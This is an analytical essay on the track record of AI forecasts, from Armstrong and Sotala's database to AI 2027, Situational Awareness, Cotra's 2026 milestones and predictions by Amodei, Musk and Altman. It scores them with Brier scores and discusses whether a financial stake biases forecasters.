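AI probably didn't cause all of the decline. It began within weeks of GPT-4's release, and that autumn only about 4% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Interest rates had risen from near zero to about 5% in little over a year, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Higher rates and overhiring explain 2023 better than AI does, but they explain less of the continued weakness in 2026, when coding agents can do much of what a junior programmer used to do.

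If AI were replacing beginners, the first sign would probably be a fall in hiring, because a manager can leave a vacancy open without dismissing anyone. High interest rates would also be expected to reduce hiring. Some employers may be hiring less because they expect AI to do the work later, in which case AI would be reducing employment before it had replaced any labour. Comparing junior hiring for jobs that AI can and can't do within the same company would help to separate these causes, because interest rates affect the whole company.

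## How past predictions turned out

A judge can score a prediction fairly only if it has a probability, a deadline, and an outcome clear enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. "There is an 80% chance that AI will solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad" meets all three requirements, unlike "AI will transform science," which meets none.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened:

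score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts.

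Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters can expect the best (lowest) score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she forecasts 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But if it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, and the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards forecasters both for calibration and for telling the wet days from the dry ones.

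Most statements by company leaders can't be scored this way because they come without a probability. Amodei's remark that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer is consistent with its arrival in almost any year from 2026 on. When Altman calls a goal "plausible", a judge has to choose a probability for him, and the score depends largely on that choice. If the goal isn't met, the forecast scores 0.09 if the judge reads "plausible" as 30% and 0.49 if the judge reads it as 70%.

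A single forecast is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in ten predictions made with 90% confidence. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

### Why famous failures mislead

Sceptics often quote old predictions that turned out to be wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such quotations show that eminent people can be badly wrong, but not how often, because the people who collect them are looking for mistakes. They tend to leave out forecasts that held up. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

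The record of AGI forecasts is also biased, because until AGI exists, a forecast can be proved wrong only by being too early. A 1970 forecast of AGI by 1985 has already failed, while a forecast of 2200 may miss by much more but can't be marked wrong yet. Any count of failures made before AGI arrives will therefore make forecasters look too optimistic.

### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) avoided hand-picked examples by using a database of 257 AI predictions that other researchers had compiled from a systematic search of the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

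Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which appeared in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the other 33. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and their lead times had been spread in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a joke that AI researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

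Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Their analysis had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

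Armstrong grouped the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people outside both AI and futurism. Half of the predictions from that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The samples are small, but the gap between people working on AGI and other AI researchers is large enough to matter for any argument about who has an interest in early dates.

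After the correction, the tendency to predict a date about twenty years away was weaker but still present. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that older and newer predictions had similar distributions, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not responding to events. That criticism applies less well to recent forecasts, which have changed a lot since 2020, usually after new models came out.

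### What forecasters expected of 2025

Short-term forecasts are more useful for judging accuracy because they can soon be checked against what happened. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

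| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
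| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for mathematics and machine learning were very close to the actual results. FrontierMath was a little easier to predict than it appears from the table, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24% by the time some people answered. On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into systems attracts scrutiny.

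The largest forecasting error was on revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even threefold growth from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

A few questions asked for probabilities, so they can be scored. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for their ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that it would raise the biological and chemical risk from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge calibration, and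 OpenAI decided the outcomes. But the low figure for biology fits a separate study, in which superforecasters and biologists also greatly underestimated how much AI would help people without training.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. It publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

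Being right 48% of the time isn't enough to establish whether the authors are good forecasters, because they gave no probabilities. That rate would be excellent for events with a one-in-five chance and poor for near-certainties. The authors say most of the events they predicted were unlikely, which is probably true of particular takeovers. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, they did best on what companies would build and how people would adopt it (75%, with half credit) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each).

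Many of the missed predictions were too early. In 2023 the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody was known to have done so by the deadline, but spending passed that level soon afterwards. Partial hits give graders more room to be generous. Five of the ten predictions from 2025 were graded as partial hits, compared with eight of the 59 before, and giving them half credit raises the 2025 score from 20% to 45%.

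### Measuring the pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario with many dated details, so its authors can check how fast real events are following it. For each measure, they compare actual progress with the scenario's progress by the same date. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means that one year of the scenario's progress takes two years.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was among the slowest. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

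The 65% depends on how one averages. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The authors chose to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they thought gave it too much weight. This choice is reasonable, but they were judging their own work. An error in their published graph adds to the uncertainty. AI's time horizon on coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory their model had produced, but at 0.66 times the pace of the one in the graph.

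In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase was probably real, given how much models improved that spring. But the group had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-Bench, as out of date, and removing a slow measure raises the average even if nothing speeds up. Another change pushed the estimate down. The group now thinks AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than previously assumed, so actual progress on that measure started further behind the prediction.

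Later evidence is closer to the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Anthropic passed that in the third quarter. The scenario also predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. Lifland and colleagues' reading of the METR assessment in November implied about 1.7 times, though the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. The predicted valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company looks less accurate, since OpenAI's latest reported valuation was half that.

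The authors grade the scenario's events as well as its quantitative predictions. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 they thought the lead was two months at most. The scenario has China merging its AI projects under state control in mid-2026, and the authors found no sign of this. They were nearly right about how far China's models would trail, predicting six months when the gap was about seven.

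Narrative predictions are much harder to grade than numerical ones. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists parallels with real events that its author, a forecaster who had worked on the original timelines, calls scarily close. In one, the scenario has a laboratory sideline individual staff who sympathise with AI safety, while the real event was the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, a label that a federal judge blocked. These are different events on the same theme, and the real one came about a year earlier. A long story offers many chances for a match like this, and the author admits that he can't measure how many details were right.

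A pace of 75% may also be weaker evidence for the scenario than it appears. In *AI 2027*, progress speeds up sharply in 2027, when AI takes over AI research. The two years compared so far cover only the early part of the scenario, when progress is comparatively ordinary.

### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made similar predictions in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Two years later, three of its eight main predictions were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were not yet due.

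His clearest success was on investment, which has exceeded his projections. He also expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year, with half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) coming from better algorithms, and this is close to current estimates. He predicted that models would outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. By mid-2026, the best evidence on this was GPT-5.4's score of about 83% on GDPval, a test of well-specified professional tasks. If the prediction requires models to do graduates' work in actual offices, it remains open.

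Aschenbrenner wrongly predicted that open models would fade as American companies guarded their methods. The best models are still proprietary, but Chinese companies have been releasing open models only months behind them. This weakens his argument for treating models' weights as state secrets, because secrecy is much less useful if a rival can download something nearly as good half a year later.

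AI revenue has also grown more slowly than he sketched. In his sketch, it reached about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the highest estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion.

Aschenbrenner's open predictions are that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the American government will start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" rather than giving a probability, so nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score for that forecast, even after the deadline. His correct predictions so far mostly extended trends that were visible in 2024, and his boldest claims are still untested.

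### Ten forecasts with probabilities

In January, Ajeya Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 easier to grade by setting two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she put at 20%. She reviewed the forecasts on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Task at 80% | August | Task at 20% | August |
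|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a practised top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
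| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

If Cotra is perfectly calibrated, AI will manage four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, giving her a Brier score of 0.16. By mid-August it had managed three of the easier ones, counting the visual novel. It was unclear whether AI had managed the journal paper, because it had proved publishable results but people doubted that it could explain them well enough. OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October makes it hard to deny that AI has now managed that task. Cotra will score 0.22 if nothing else on the list happens, or 0.10 if AI also manages the party and the short film.

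Cotra judged, by impression rather than calculation, that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She points out that tasks which are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Two models, Fable and Sol, helped with the grading and gave different assessments of whether an AI had organised a birthday party. Fable's assessment was that one probably had, without anyone reporting it. Cotra accepted Sol's assessment, which required an example.

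### Amodei on 90% of code

At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months", which means by 10 September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, the prediction failed by a wide margin. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F.

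Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) took the more charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic. It drew on conversations with staff to estimate how much of the code merged (accepted into shared programs) at Anthropic came from AI. Anthropic later published its own figure in *When AI builds itself*. For other companies, DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) averages developers' own estimates at more than 400 firms.

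| Period | Code covered | AI's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Redwood Research's estimate |
| Early 2026 | DX's client firms | 27.4% | Developers' estimates |
| Spring 2026 | DX's client firms | 51.9% | Developers' estimates |
| Spring 2026 | Merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | Anthropic's data |
| Spring 2026 | All code at Anthropic, with scripts and experiments | Over 90% | Its leaders' estimate |

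So the prediction failed even for Anthropic. If "three to six months" means a 65% chance within six, as Redwood Research suggests, its Brier score is 0.42. The post's estimate for reaching 90% was 9 to 15 months. After 15 months, Anthropic gave a figure of "more than 80%" for merged code, so that estimate may also have been a little early.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged Amodei's prediction less harshly. The writer had saved it for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but then thought AI might well be producing 90% of all new lines of code by March 2026. The DX survey points to a much lower number, but it may understate AI's share of lines, because developers were probably estimating how much of their work they delegate and AI writes longer code than people do. Amodei overestimated the speed of the change but got its direction right, which is a much better result than an F suggests.

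He defended the prediction only in a weaker form. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. News reports mostly left out this qualification.

Amodei has since made a similar forecast. Fortune (2026) reports that he said at Davos in January that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most of software engineering. The twelve months end in January 2027.

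### Musk on AGI

In April 2024 Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked Elon Musk when AGI would arrive. Musk defined it as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and said it was "probably next year, within two years". That gives two deadlines, the end of 2025 and April 2026.

Both dates passed without such a system. Four months after the second, Cotra still considered AI far from being able to organise a wedding, which many people of ordinary ability can do. AI now outperforms nearly every mathematician at proving theorems, but that is only one field, and the most famous results came later in the year.

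In early 2026, Musk expected AGI by the end of that year, about as long a wait as he had expected two years earlier. Someone who always predicts AGI within a year or so will eventually be right, but their forecast can't be used to tell which year it will arrive.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal. The quotations come from *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Ammon News' reprint of an Engadget report.

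OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Coding agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions.

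These figures are stronger evidence of heavy use than of ability. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the 3.1 days measure how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't disprove the claim, but it leaves some doubt about tasks that take days.

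OpenAI met its deadline by its own definition and measurements, and a fair-minded outsider might well agree that it did. That is a better result than Amodei's or Musk's. But Altman had called the goal the core thrust of the company's research, so reaching it is partly evidence of effort, since a company has more control over its own targets than over forecasts about the rest of the world.

### Forecasts that were too slow

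Several careful forecasts underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' median was 2.3% and the experts' was 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the two medians have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84.

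A year before that tournament, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict what the best AI score would be in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected about 13%, but the best score was 50%.

In early March, Cotra already thought her January forecast of AI's time horizon was too low, though people had told her that her forecasts for the year were probably too bullish. METR's November finding about Anthropic also exceeded what the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecaster had considered likely.

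Forecasters seem to make this mistake when they assume that very fast growth must soon slow down. The assumption works well in geopolitics, where superforecasters earned their reputations, but it worked badly for AI companies' revenue in 2025.

The forecasts that predicted change too quickly were more often about how people would respond. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected public concern about technology to grow about fivefold, but it rose by about half. The AI Futures Project's largest error in its August grading was also about public attention. Developers miss their dates for data centres, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists, although the software did learn to read many scans. SWE-Bench, a test of coding ability, is an exception, since survey respondents and *AI 2027* both expected faster progress on it than occurred. Still, someone who had slightly raised every forecast of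 ability and revenue, and delayed every forecast of public and political reaction, would have done better than most.

### Does a financial stake predict error?

Predicting that AI will soon do most office work helps company leaders raise money, hire researchers and sell long contracts. Critics therefore argue that listeners should discount these leaders' predictions.

An incentive to make a claim can leave it uninformative, even if the claim is true. If Musk would have said "next year" in any year, a listener learns nothing from it about when AGI will come. A forecast should be discounted less if the forecaster changes it with the evidence or would lose something by being wrong. Amodei's refusal to order $5 trillion of computing is better evidence of what he expects than any interview, because a mistaken order would have bankrupted him.

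The record of errors only partly fits the critics' argument. Amodei and Musk gave dates that were too early, as the critics would expect. But OpenAI was on time by its own account, and people with no AI company to promote made errors in both directions. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Superforecasters, who perhaps have the least at stake, greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. FutureSearch's forecasters expected superhuman coders in 2032, later than the scenario did, and a year afterward they moved the date to 2031.

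Belief and financial interest are also hard to separate. In Armstrong's corrected figures, people working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Working on AGI may have made them optimistic, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it. The head of an AI company would probably expect early dates even without owning shares. Comparing the forecasts of employees who kept their shares with those of colleagues who sold them would help separate the effect of financial interest from that of belief.

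The effect of having a stake is easier to see in how people describe results. Amodei called his prediction "absolutely true" when the real share was probably about half. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, wrote that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from AI, according to Fortune. Months later Anthropic's own data gave a lower figure for merged code. Redwood Research advises trusting the company's specific, written claims more than its leaders' casual remarks, and these two cases support that advice. Redwood also notes that Anthropic has a reason to be careful, because its plans for reducing AI risks depend on people believing what it says about its models.

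Self-grading can still be honest. Although the AI Futures Project had a reputation to protect, it reported that its scenario was behind schedule, admitted the error in its graph and published its calculations. Outsiders can therefore redo the average if they prefer and get 84%. They can't check OpenAI's intern this way, because the tasks and the records of agents' performance are inside the company.

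### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

So far, accuracy on one-year questions hasn't distinguished between people who disagree about when AGI will arrive, which makes a good record on those questions less reassuring. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

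Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, have publicly disagreed by decades about when AGI will arrive, in large part because they disagree about what benchmarks mean. Someone who expects AI to pass every test on the list by next year can still think the tests leave out most of what a job requires, and would score just as well as Lifland on the survey. Patel has argued that models are becoming impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict. The best evidence against him is revenue, which grew faster than either group expected.

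Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between progress that comes from steady work, which people forecast fairly well, and progress that depends on a new insight, which they forecast badly. In 2012 they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, and took its age as a sign that nobody was about to solve it. Trends in compute and benchmark scores come mostly from steady work. A good record of forecasting them is some reason to trust a person's AGI forecast if AGI needs only more of the same work. That record is much weaker evidence about the date if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, although AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might also help to find that idea.

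AGI forecasts have also been unstable over periods when short-term forecasts did reasonably well. Lifland had sensible reasons each time he revised his date for the Automated Coder, but a date that can move by a year and a half in three months isn't precise enough to distinguish 2029 from 2031.

AGI will also arrive only once, so nobody can build a record of predicting it. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of AGI before 2029 will get a Brier score of 0.25 on that question whatever happens. A better test would be a milestone closer to AGI than a benchmark score, such as AI carrying out a major model-training project without help. OpenAI's automated researcher, due by March 2028, is one such milestone. It would be a stronger test if OpenAI and an outside judge agreed beforehand on what the system has to do.
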